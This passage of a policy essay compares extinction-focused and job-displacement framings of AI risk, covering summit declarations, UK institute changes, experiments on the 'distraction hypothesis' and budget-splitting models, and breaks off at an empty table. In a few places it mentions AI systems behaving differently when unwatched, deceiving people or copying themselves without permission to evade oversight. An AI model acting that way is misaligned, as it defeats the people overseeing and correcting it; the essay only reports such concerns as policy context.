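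You could learn more from smaller events. If developers could show independent testers that they reliably contain their strongest models, and keep doing so as the models improved, the second expert would look much more credible. If they kept failing to do so as their systems became more capable each year, the first expert would look much more credible, even if hardly anybody had lost a job.

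## Which questions each view leads people to ask

Two people can agree about how fast AI will advance and still ask different questions about it, partly because they frame the issue differently. One may ask whether anybody could stop a dangerous system, while the other may ask how workers replaced by AI will pay their rent.

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, says that people frame an issue by defining a problem, naming its cause, making a moral judgement and suggesting a remedy. His example is American news about foreign affairs during the cold war, in which reporters identified civil wars as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheist aggressors, and presented American support for the other side as the solution.

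What people leave out can matter as much as what they include. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72 per cent chose the first programme. Kahneman and Tversky then gave an equally accurate description of the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the first, and its support fell to 22 per cent.

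Entman warns that a frame doesn't always influence people. Someone with strong views on civil liberties may reject compulsory AIDS testing even if a pollster mentions only public health. The disease experiment is also simpler than the dispute about AI, because Kahneman and Tversky described one set of outcomes in two ways. Extinction and unemployment are different outcomes, and a person may worry more about one of them for reasons unrelated to wording.

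### Two framings of one AI system

Take a single AI system that can do most office work, from settling insurance claims to writing software, for less than the staff cost now. People who hold the two views might describe it like this:

| | Long-horizon view | Near-term view |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | People may be unable to correct or stop it | Office workers may lose their income |
| Cause | Developers are racing to build systems they don't fully understand | Employers save money by replacing staff, and the law lets them keep the savings |
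| Moral judgement | Nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's lives | Workers shouldn't bear the cost of their employers' gains |
| Remedy | Safety tests, limits on development, agreements between states | Income support, bargaining rights, taxes on the gains |

Both views could be true, but someone who starts from the long-run view will want to hear from computer scientists and security researchers. They will ask whether a system behaves the same way when it has no sign that anyone is watching, and whether it could copy itself to other computers. The useful data are test results and incident records, many of which only the developers hold. The relevant institutions are government testing bodies and the few states where companies build the most advanced AI.

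Someone who sees advanced AI as a question about workers' livelihoods now will turn to labour economists, unions and the workers themselves. They will ask which employers have bought an AI system, whether those employers hire fewer people, and what the people they turned away now earn. Payroll records and job advertisements can help answer these questions. Most countries already have labour ministries, courts and benefit offices that can act on the answers.

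The same fact can also mean different things to different people. Suppose a test shows that the system can work for 40 hours without help. A safety researcher may think of the damage it could do in that time before anyone noticed, while a union official may think of the week's wages an employer would no longer have to pay.

Fully solving the problem that one view raises can leave the other view's problem untouched. If developers made an AI system perfectly obedient, it would replace clerks more reliably than before, and a government that compensated workers for every lost wage would not make the system any easier to switch off.

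### One company, two accounts of the future

In the second week of September 2026, people at Anthropic publicly gave both kinds of account. On Tuesday night, Coxon, who had resigned that day, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger agreed and added that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A third researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). None of the three mentioned jobs in the statements Axios quoted.

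The same week, Anthropic published its economists' scenarios for 2030, which leave out catastrophic risk. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this omission and others, such as politics and recessions. They had good reason to keep the model simple, and nothing suggests they meant to hide the danger.

The two accounts are partly about the same development, though. Anthropic says its extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, and Coxon accused the company of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". In the economists' account, such AI leads to growth of 15 per cent a year and the main challenge is to share the gains, while Coxon says it could lead to everyone's death.

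The scenarios therefore can't show whether the richest future is worth having. Suppose there is a one in four chance that AI starts to improve itself quickly, and that Hubinger's 10 per cent chance of extinction comes entirely from that case. The chance of extinction would then be 40 per cent if AI improved itself and zero if it didn't. Someone who compared the scenarios only by output and jobs would miss the most important difference between them. Assigning all the risk to one case is an invented assumption, but speed and danger are probably linked if self-improvement causes both.

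The model also can't show what would happen to a particular clerk. Economists who reviewed it pointed out that it doesn't follow individual workers, so it describes only roughly what they lose when they are displaced.

The warnings have different gaps. They give a probability with no calculation behind it and don't explain how the catastrophe would happen. Axios called them "impossible to validate or appraise", but argued that ignoring people who had seen unreleased models would be reckless. Marks's remark that senior employees tend to be more worried is evidence of what people at the companies believe, which is weaker than evidence about the systems. A worker also can't learn from the warnings what to expect if the catastrophe never comes.

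In Entman's terms, Coxon defined a problem, named a cause (the companies' race) and made a moral judgement (that they were "gambling with our lives"). He offered no remedy, and Fortune (2026) complained that he hadn't said what anybody should do. The economists mentioned remedies such as retraining and new kinds of income support, but these would help people live with powerful AI rather than stop companies from building it.

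Entman also argues that journalists can report facts that don't fit a frame without challenging it. Axios did something like this in its article on the scenarios. It noted that the model left out catastrophic risk and mentioned the researchers' warning in brackets, after a long account of growth and unemployment. A reader would learn that the warning existed, but not that it might change how to read the figures.

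### What the summits put on the agenda

Governments also choose which questions to ask, and four international summits on AI show how their choices changed. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", on purpose or by accident. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, mentions employment only in a list of areas where people already use AI, such as housing and transport. It acknowledges risks in those areas but does not mention job loss.

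The discussions were broader than the declaration. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that some participants suggested AI's effects on society might be an urgent threat to democracy and equality. Participants also noted that dealing with the dangers of advanced AI was "not mutually exclusive" with dealing with existing harms. But the summary's discussion of work is about skills and access to "newly created jobs". The unions and campaign groups that had protested before the summit could reasonably have felt that nobody had answered them.

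Ministers were more specific about extreme risk at Seoul in May 2024. Their statement, included in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes AI that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and AI that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers say much less about work. They hope AI will reduce the burden on employees, and they welcome efforts to retrain workers as "confident users and developers of AI", in a paragraph that is otherwise mostly about energy and the environment.

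The emphasis changed at the Paris summit in February 2025. The summit's statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) makes the future of work one of six main priorities and proposes a network of observatories to study AI's effects on the job market. It praises the earlier summits' work on safety but doesn't mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. The signatories included China but not the United States or the United Kingdom.

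Both countries and 88 others endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists its seven themes, which include access to AI, economic growth and "human capital". The declaration discusses work in terms of training and retraining, and the countries "take note" of some voluntary principles for these. It refers to "potential security aspects" of AI but does not mention loss of control. Companies at the summit made separate commitments to produce evidence on jobs and skills, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

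Extreme risk disappeared from the declarations after Seoul, but none of the four says that AI may leave people without work. Even in Paris, where work was one of the priorities, the countries spoke of shaping labour markets "positively". Supporters of the near-term view therefore have little reason to count the change as a victory.

The documents can't show that one way of framing AI prevailed over another, because each summit had a different host with its own interests. The number of countries also grew from 28 to 90, and a text that 90 governments can accept may have to avoid more subjects. Some governments had also changed by then.

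The declarations also don't record everything governments were doing. At Bletchley, governments commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It became the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition covers hiring and freelance work as well as safety. Leaders had dropped extreme risk from their declarations, but experts were still studying it for them, along with jobs, one of the main concerns of the near-term view.

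### From safety to security in Britain

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four days after the Paris summit opened. The institute kept its interest in extreme risk and dropped a different concern, so this was not the same change of emphasis, though it may look similar.

When the UK's AI Safety Institute began in November 2023, its remit ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely, according to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the renamed institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also get a new team on criminal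 misuse.

Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, insisted that the institute's work "won't change". He told the UK Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had always had. That seems to conflict with the launch announcement, which had named bias first. Critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* objected to the narrower remit.

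Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes and, citing Bengio's report, that danger could come "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals who misuse them. Danger from the models themselves is the central fear of the long-horizon view, so that fear was still present after the change to the word "security".

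Job loss was on neither list of risks. The government gave it to other officials, in an AI and the Future of Work Unit set up in January 2026. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), published that month, admitted that the evidence did "not yet provide clear answers" to many of the questions that mattered most for policy. In February, Lord Pitkeathley asked in the House of Lords how the government would speed up the Security Institute's research on threats to economic stability from labour market changes. Lord Leong answered by pointing to the new unit, which he said the institute supported (Hansard's *AI* (2026)).

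The unit has since become part of a separate AI Economics Institute, chaired by the economist Simon Johnson. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute*, its task is to study productivity, growth and the labour market. Britain therefore has one institute for each column of the earlier table, covering most of that column's questions.

This division has a practical advantage, because testing whether a model can help build a weapon takes different skills from analysing payroll records. But it suits the combined view less well. Suppose officials wanted to know whether people who lose their jobs to AI also lose political influence. Because the question involves both jobs and power, the economists and the security researchers might each leave it to the other group. Someone would have to assign it to one institute or ask both to study it together.

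### Comparing the money

Funding also affects which questions get answers. According to Bristow and colleagues, researchers who study present harms complain that work on existential risk takes money and talent their field needs. They think the safety side has been better organised, and better at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential jobs. Some on the safety side dispute that there is any imbalance.

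That argument is mostly about research on bias and discrimination, so it has little bearing on workers' incomes. To find out whether AI safety gets more money than workers do, someone would have to decide what counts as money for workers, which could be funding for research on AI and jobs, grants to unions, retraining, or unemployment benefits.

Whether AI safety or workers appear to get more money can depend on which spending is counted. Suppose, using invented figures, that in one year foundations give $100 million for research on AI safety and $20 million for research on AI and jobs, while a government spends $5 billion on retraining. Safety gets five times as much if you count only research grants, but workers get about 50 times as much if you include retraining. Real comparisons can go wrong in the same way.

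Greaves and MacAskill's figure of less than $30 million a year, for example, was what one major foundation spent on AI safety several years ago. It leaves out spending by governments and AI companies, so comparing it with a national retraining budget, or with all university spending on labour economics, would be misleading. Company spending is especially hard to classify, because a team that stops a chatbot from following harmful instructions is doing safety research but also making the product easier to sell.

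A fair comparison would count only research spending on both sides in a single year, and would compare company and government money separately. Even that wouldn't show which side deserved more. Safety researchers may need expensive computers, while an economist with access to payroll records may need only a small team. Most of the cost of protecting incomes would come after the research, in payments to people who had lost their jobs.

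### What both views tend to leave out

People who disagree about a remedy may overlook the same alternatives. Entman's example is the US debate before the 1991 Gulf War. Politicians argued about whether to attack Iraq at once or try sanctions first, and journalists covered that disagreement in detail. Hardly anyone on either side proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so it was barely part of the debate. People who hold the two views of AI may also overlook some of the same questions.

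Both views can overlook unpaid work. Someone who looks after an elderly parent without pay has no wage to lose from that work, so she doesn't appear in figures on displacement. If a laid-off clerk stops looking for a job to care for her grandchildren, she also drops out of the unemployment rate. AI might make work at home easier, for example by filling in forms or helping children with their homework. Korinek and colleagues leave such benefits out of their model, and GDP largely excludes them. Economists could therefore miss both a harm and a gain. In a calculation about extinction, the carer counts as one life among billions, and her work doesn't affect the result.

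Informal workers have no contract and often no official record. A man who types letters for cash outside a government office in a poor country could lose his customers to a free chatbot. No company would announce a layoff, and he wouldn't appear in the payroll records that economists use to study AI. Many of the near-term view's usual remedies, such as notice periods and severance pay, also depend on having an employer. Anthropic takes its description of jobs from a list of tasks that the US Department of Labor compiled for American occupations, and that list may describe his work badly or not at all.

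Both views also focus heavily on rich countries. Korinek and colleagues model only the United States, and most of the evidence on young workers comes from there and from Europe. Much of the long-horizon advice is for the few governments and companies that control advanced AI. Other countries would suffer just as much from a catastrophe but have little say over how companies build the systems. The participants at Bletchley similarly acknowledged that developing countries may be unable to build AI themselves but still feel its effects strongly.

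The New Delhi declaration suggests that many governments also ask whether their people will be able to use AI at all. Its list of themes begins with affordable access to computing, data networks and other resources. A country whose clinics have too few doctors may be hurt more by lacking a good medical chatbot than by losing the jobs it would replace. Wider access could still put the letter-typist out of work, and it would not make the most powerful systems safer.

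## Whether attention to one risk takes attention from the other

The distraction hypothesis is true only if warnings of extinction cause people to give AI's present harms less attention than they otherwise would. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) applies the hypothesis to workers, arguing that talk of existential risk diverts policy attention and funding, and that governments should turn to observable harms such as labour displacement. Governments may well neglect displaced workers, but that alone doesn't support the hypothesis, because they neglected many such workers long before they heard of superintelligence.

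### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from newspapers and blogs, including the *Nature* editorial of 2023:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, helps AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
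2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues reject both. One of them, Risto Uuk, had a stake in the answer because he worked for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. The other six listed only academic posts.

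These are their main points about the first premise:

| Claimed effect | Reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Executives dominate the debate | They are prominent because they were already rich and powerful, and many academics and campaigners also warn of extinction |
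| Companies talk about future risks | They also respond to present scandals, as Google did in 2024 when it withdrew an image generator that produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

The reply about investment is convincing, since ChatGPT came out six months before the extinction statement and gave investors a product to pay for. Swoboda and colleagues have less evidence about executives. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) shows one way to gather more. The study listed everyone who testified at six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, to see who was included and who was left out. Somebody could make the same list for hearings on social media, where few witnesses warn of extinction. If executives made up as large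 a share of the witnesses there, they didn't need talk of extinction to be invited.

Both sides compare AI companies' tactics with those of tobacco companies. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products. They think AI companies would be gambling if they played up the risks, because frightened politicians might regulate them sooner. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) says that AI companies do play up the risks. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies decided to respond to damaging research by asking for more research. AI companies, he argues, instead flood the debate with possible future risks. He may be right about what they intend, but critics also need to show that the tactic works.

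Some of the evidence on legislation is out of date. Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job displacement. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration began dismantling Biden's AI policies after the 2024 election because it saw them as barriers to innovation. Present harms therefore lost official attention in Washington, but the stated reason was to speed AI up, which people who feared extinction would be unlikely to want.

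The second premise fails if attention to AI can grow. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds 20 hearings a year, two of them on AI and jobs. If warnings of extinction persuade it to hold two hearings on superintelligence, it could make room by dropping two on fisheries instead of the two on jobs. Swoboda and colleagues think that interest in extinction may even increase interest in AI's other risks, but they concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a developer who spends a month removing biased material from training data may do nothing to make a future system easier to control.

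The conclusion that the hypothesis is "largely unsupported" is fair. But it rests mostly on the fact that nobody has demonstrated the causal steps, and those steps could still occur.

### What headlines do to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis on individuals in three online experiments in 2024. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans in February (Study 1), 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May (Study 2), and 4,800 Americans in June (Study 3).

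Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used three measures:

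- capability: how likely AI is to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it
- likelihood: how likely the outcome is within ten years
- impact: how significant the outcome would be if it happened

In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked only about capability. They realised that people's answers might mix likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions about each in Study 2 and used all three questions in Study 3.

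The headlines about extinction did affect people. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1, and by 0.25 in Study 3. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen. This is how those ratings changed:

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
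| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if P is below 0.05. The adjusted P allows for the number of hypotheses, which was 27 in Study 2. If the headlines had affected nothing and the tests were independent, there would still have been a 75 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁷) of at least one unadjusted P below 0.05.

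The only fall is in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The adjusted P of 0.051 is too close to the threshold to dismiss the result for that reason alone. A better reason to doubt it is that the rating rose slightly in the larger Study 3. The figures for Study 3 imply a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 looks unlikely there. However, half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so the headlines might have had some effect in Britain that they didn't have in the United States.

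Together, the experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They also rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took extinction literally, and suggests that a ten-point scale is a crude way to measure how bad people think an outcome would be.

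Rating risks also doesn't force anyone to choose between them. A participant can give both risks nine out of ten, but a foundation with $10 million has to decide how to divide it. Legislators have limited time for debate, editors have one front page a day, and a doctoral student usually picks one subject. Hoes and Gilardi studied members of the public, so their results can't show how warnings of extinction affect any of these people at work. An experiment with five headlines also can't show what years of such warnings do. Hoes's conclusion in a University of Zurich press release was more cautious than the paper's title. It said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

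The British public still worries about jobs after three years of warnings about extinction from AI. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created. A single survey can't show whether they would have worried more without those warnings.

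### Parliaments, newsrooms and research careers

Swoboda and colleagues take most of their evidence on institutions from a 2023 review by Grunewald. Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had grown or held steady, and organisations working on those harms were still receiving funding. Extreme risk dominated the Bletchley summit, but Swoboda and colleagues find this unsurprising at an international meeting, just as climate summits focus on global warming rather than air pollution.

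These indicators are early and weak. They cover only the months after the warnings of spring 2023, and foundations can take a long time to change what they fund. ChatGPT was also making people curious about AI in general, so searches for AI ethics could have risen even if talk of extinction was drawing some attention away from the subject.

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) provides better evidence about legislators, based on 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Legislators talked more about AI over that period, and also more about AI and work, though the latter was still the subject of fewer than one speech in a hundred in 2026. They clearly didn't drop the subject of work when warnings of extinction spread, but they might have said more about it without those warnings.

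Chueri and Törnberg also recorded what legislators proposed to do about AI's effects on work. Adopting AI and investing in it made up 55.2% of the mentions of a response, regulating or restricting it 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensating people who lose out only 2.3%. A worker who expects to need income support has good reason to feel overlooked. Fear of extinction is probably not why compensation gets so little attention, because a politician who feared extinction would be unlikely to want companies to adopt AI faster. If anything is crowding out compensation, enthusiasm for AI is a more likely cause. Conservative, liberal and radical-right parties mostly described AI as an opportunity, and parties in government did so more than parties in opposition.

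American states show the same enthusiasm. When Migineishvili and colleagues did their study, 31 states had set up committees on AI and 18 had published reports. The researchers read all the reports and found that the committees emphasised benefits more than risks, which they tended to discuss only briefly.

Journalists seem to favour concrete harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news coverage with the academic papers in a large catalogue of AI risks, and found that the news focused more than the papers did on tangible effects on society, such as economic harm, misinformation and misuse. Misuse was the second most common type of risk in the news and the third in the papers. This counts against the idea that editors care only about doomsday, but misuse can mean anything from fraud to a biological weapon. The comparison also doesn't show how news coverage or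 academic work changed when warnings of extinction became common.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) counted papers at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. It classed 2,874 as purely about AI safety, 2,959 as purely about AI ethics, and 609 as about both. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields.

If safety research had been drawing people away from ethics for years, ethics would probably no longer have about as many papers as safety. However, the near-tie depends partly on the choice of conferences, since two of the 12 specialise in ethics and fairness. Established researchers who never move between the fields aren't lost to either, but the fields may still compete for students who haven't yet joined one. Roytburg and Miller also describe AI ethics as research on fairness, accountability and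 transparency, so their count can't show whether AI safety has attracted people who would otherwise have studied employment.

### When people have to choose

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, had people choose between messages about AI instead of rating each one. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper openly argues for mobilising the public to demand policies against AI's risks, including extinction. The study was meant to find out which messages would help do that.

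They surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025, using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and the least compelling of four messages chosen at random. Each person therefore saw each message about three times.

Messages about jobs did best on average, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk did worst. The existential risk messages came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

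The method only ranks messages against each other, so the top message might still persuade hardly anyone. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of political action as the answer, and often felt it was up to them to retrain. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad sentence can lower a theme's average a lot. A single message about a chatbot therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

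A British trial had a similar result to Seismic's test on extinction but not on jobs. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms in March 2026 and then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job loss scored 58 and human extinction 14. Seismic's test had no environmental messages, so it didn't compare job loss with the theme that scored highest in Britain. Social Change Lab also hoped to help campaigners. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, it promised results that AI safety campaigners could use immediately.

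Neither test shows how years of warnings have affected the public, and polling figures differ. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60 per cent across various polls. The essay cites Seismic for a fall from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Differently worded questions might explain the gap, but nobody can tell whether fear of extinction and fear of job loss rise together or one displaces the other until someone asks the same questions every year.

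### Whether talk of jobs hides extreme risks

People who hold the long-horizon view could make the reverse claim, that attention to jobs takes attention from extreme risks. The message tests make this at least as plausible as the original claim. If the public can care about only one of the two, it will probably choose jobs. Campaigners who talk about jobs because the subject is popular might then get laws that deal only with jobs.

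*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that a narrow worry can lead to broad rules. After Molly Russell's death, her father spoke publicly about the harmful content Instagram's algorithm had shown her. Britain later passed an Online Safety Act that went well beyond that harm, and ministers have kept adding to it. But it is still a law about online services. Anger about layoffs might similarly produce a wide-ranging employment law with no rule on how developers must contain a dangerous model.

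There is little evidence that attention to job loss has taken attention from extreme risk. When the summit declarations dropped extreme risk, they didn't take up job loss instead. Parliamentary speeches on AI and work are still too rare to crowd out speeches on extinction. Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read only headlines about immediate risks, so they could have checked whether those headlines made people care less about extinction, but their article concentrates on whether reading about extinction makes people care less about immediate risks.

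### A study that could settle the institutional question

To test the hypothesis on legislators, researchers would need two similar groups, one of which hears about existential risk well before the other. Campaigners could easily create such groups. According to the same essay, the campaign group ControlAI used a team of three to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. A team that small can't meet everyone at once, so it could draw lots to decide whom to approach this year and whom next year.

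Researchers would count each group's speeches, written questions and bills on AI and jobs before and after the first round of meetings. If legislators in the first group then said less about jobs than those still waiting, the hypothesis would hold for them. If they said more, concern about one AI risk would seem to lead to concern about others. Researchers would also need to count other subjects, such as fisheries, because legislators might take the time for extreme risks from those instead of from jobs. To test the reverse claim, a union could draw lots in the same way for meetings about jobs, and researchers could count what those legislators said about extreme risks.

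The study would have to be large. Suppose each legislator makes 50 speeches a year and one in a hundred is about AI and work. Two groups of 300 would then make about 150 such speeches each. If the meetings reduced that number by a tenth, the first group would make 15 fewer, but the two groups would typically differ by about 17 through chance. With two groups of 3,000, the reduction would be 150 speeches and the typical difference from chance about 55. A study of that size would need all the members of roughly nine parliaments as large as the House of Commons. Counting the speeches is feasible, since Chueri and Törnberg have used a language model to sort speeches from 33 parliaments by topic.

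Other institutions need other comparisons. For research careers, it may be best to compare applicants who narrowly won a place on an AI safety fellowship with those who narrowly missed one. If many who missed went on to study AI's effects on workers, the fellowships are taking people from that field, but not if most went to build products at AI companies. For newsrooms, a warning of extinction gets less coverage on the day of an earthquake than on a quiet day, so researchers could compare how much newspapers wrote about AI and jobs in the weeks after each. There are too few foundations for a lottery, so researchers would have to follow each one's grants for several years before and after it started funding AI safety to see which causes lost money.

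The lottery would measure effects over only a year, because the second group would hear the same warnings after that. To measure the effects of longer exposure, campaigners would have to wait several years before warning some legislators, and people who believe that extinction could come within a decade are unlikely to agree to that.

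## Which policies serve both aims and which force a choice

A government or foundation that worries about both workers' livelihoods and extreme risk still has to divide its budget between protecting workers and making advanced AI safer. The best split depends on whether each extra dollar spent on either one does as much good as the dollar before.

### Dividing a fixed budget

If returns don't diminish, each dollar spent on workers or on safety does the same amount of good no matter how much has already been spent there. Moving a dollar to the cause that does more good per dollar then always raises the total, so that cause should get the whole budget, even if the difference is slight.

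Returns usually do diminish, because a funder can pay for the most promising research first, or help the workers in most trouble. A simple way to represent this is the natural logarithm, ln, which rises by the same amount each time spending doubles. Going from $1 million to $2 million then does as much good as going from $50 million to $100 million. If the funder gives workers a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and gives safety the remaining 1 − w, it wants to make this as large as possible:

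w ln(x) + (1 − w) ln(B − x)

An extra dollar for workers adds w/x, and taking that dollar from safety subtracts (1 − w)/(B − x). The funder should keep moving money until the two are equal, which happens when

x = wB

Each concern gets a share of the budget equal to its weight. A funder with $100 million who gives safety a weight of 0.8 and workers 0.2 should therefore spend $80 million and $20 million. This is how other divisions compare, by that funder's own standards:

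| Spent on safety | Spent on workers | Does as much good as a well-divided budget of |
|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| $50 million | $50 million | $82 million |
| $99 million | $1 million | $65 million |
| $100 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Someone who cares four times as much about safety would do better to split the money equally than to spend 99 per cent of it on safety.

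The last row shows the formula's main weakness. The logarithm makes it infinitely bad to spend nothing on one of the two concerns, so the formula always recommends funding both. The formula also leaves out what other people spend. If others had already given $50 million to workers and nothing to safety, the workers' share of the $150 million total would be $30 million. Workers would already have more than that, so this funder should put all $100 million into safety. The formula is better suited to a whole society's spending than to a single foundation's.

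It also takes no account of how much good each dollar does. If every dollar for safety did a thousand times as much good, the best division would stay the same, because ln(1,000x) is ln(x) plus a constant. People who accept the expected-value case for the long-run future would put that difference in effectiveness into the weights. If they gave workers a weight of one in a million, workers would get $100 out of $100 million.

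Irreversible harm makes it harder to serve both aims. A laboratory that can contain a dangerous model might cost $90 million and be useless with only $80 million. A government can also pay laid-off workers next year some of what it failed to pay them this year, but nobody can make up for an extinction. This is a good reason to spend early on preventing a catastrophe that might come soon. But late payments can't undo all the harm to workers, since laid-off men in Pennsylvania died at much higher rates in the first year after losing their jobs.

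Some policies address both concerns, and many of the most important ones are rules that cost governments little. In the formula, however, every dollar helps with only one of the two.

### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

People can support a policy that serves both aims without settling which concern matters more. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommend what constitutional lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people who urgently need to act but can't resolve a disagreement about principles set it aside and agree on a practical measure. Governments reached the Universal Declaration of Human Rights this way.

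A rule that AI developers must publish what their systems can do would serve both aims. A safety researcher might want to know whether a system can break into computer networks, while a union official might want to know whether it can settle insurance claims. Both could support the rule without discussing the value of future generations.

Stix and Maas suggest four subjects for such agreements: military AI, disinformation, manipulation by opaque systems, and norms for publishing risky research. They mention unemployment as a possible harm, but none of the four subjects concerns jobs. A more relevant case is a letter that 40 organisations, led by think tanks and union bodies, sent to the US Congress in 2026, asking it to put workers at the centre of federal AI law. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 call for a pause, added its name later, according to the Economic Policy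 Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). This kind of agreement didn't require the institute to give its reasons, and we can't infer them from its signature.

Stix and Maas cite scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles in the 1950s and 1960s as evidence that unity works. These scientists kept to concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited such missiles. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in 2003 and, Stix and Maas think, missed a chance to influence policy. These cases are suggestive, but the missile scientists also shared a theory of why the weapons were dangerous, so the cases are better evidence that agreement helps in general than that it helps when people have different reasons for agreeing.

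Stix and Maas describe three ways in which such agreements go wrong:

- They can be brittle. Suppose a union and a safety group both support a ban on selling any model that fails a safety test. When a model passes, the safety group has what it wanted, and the union faces the layoffs alone.
- They are stopgaps. Two groups that settle quickly on one policy may never have the conversation that would have led both to prefer another.
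- They can be too vague. "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" commits nobody to anything, whereas a certification scheme with named tests does.

International declarations are most likely to fail by being vague, as when the countries at New Delhi agreed to "take note" of voluntary principles on training. For an alliance between workers and safety campaigners, the bigger danger is a split, because a system can be safe and still replace people.

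### The main policies compared

The table assumes that governments carry out each policy competently.

| Policy | Effect on workers | Effect on extreme risk | Conflict between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
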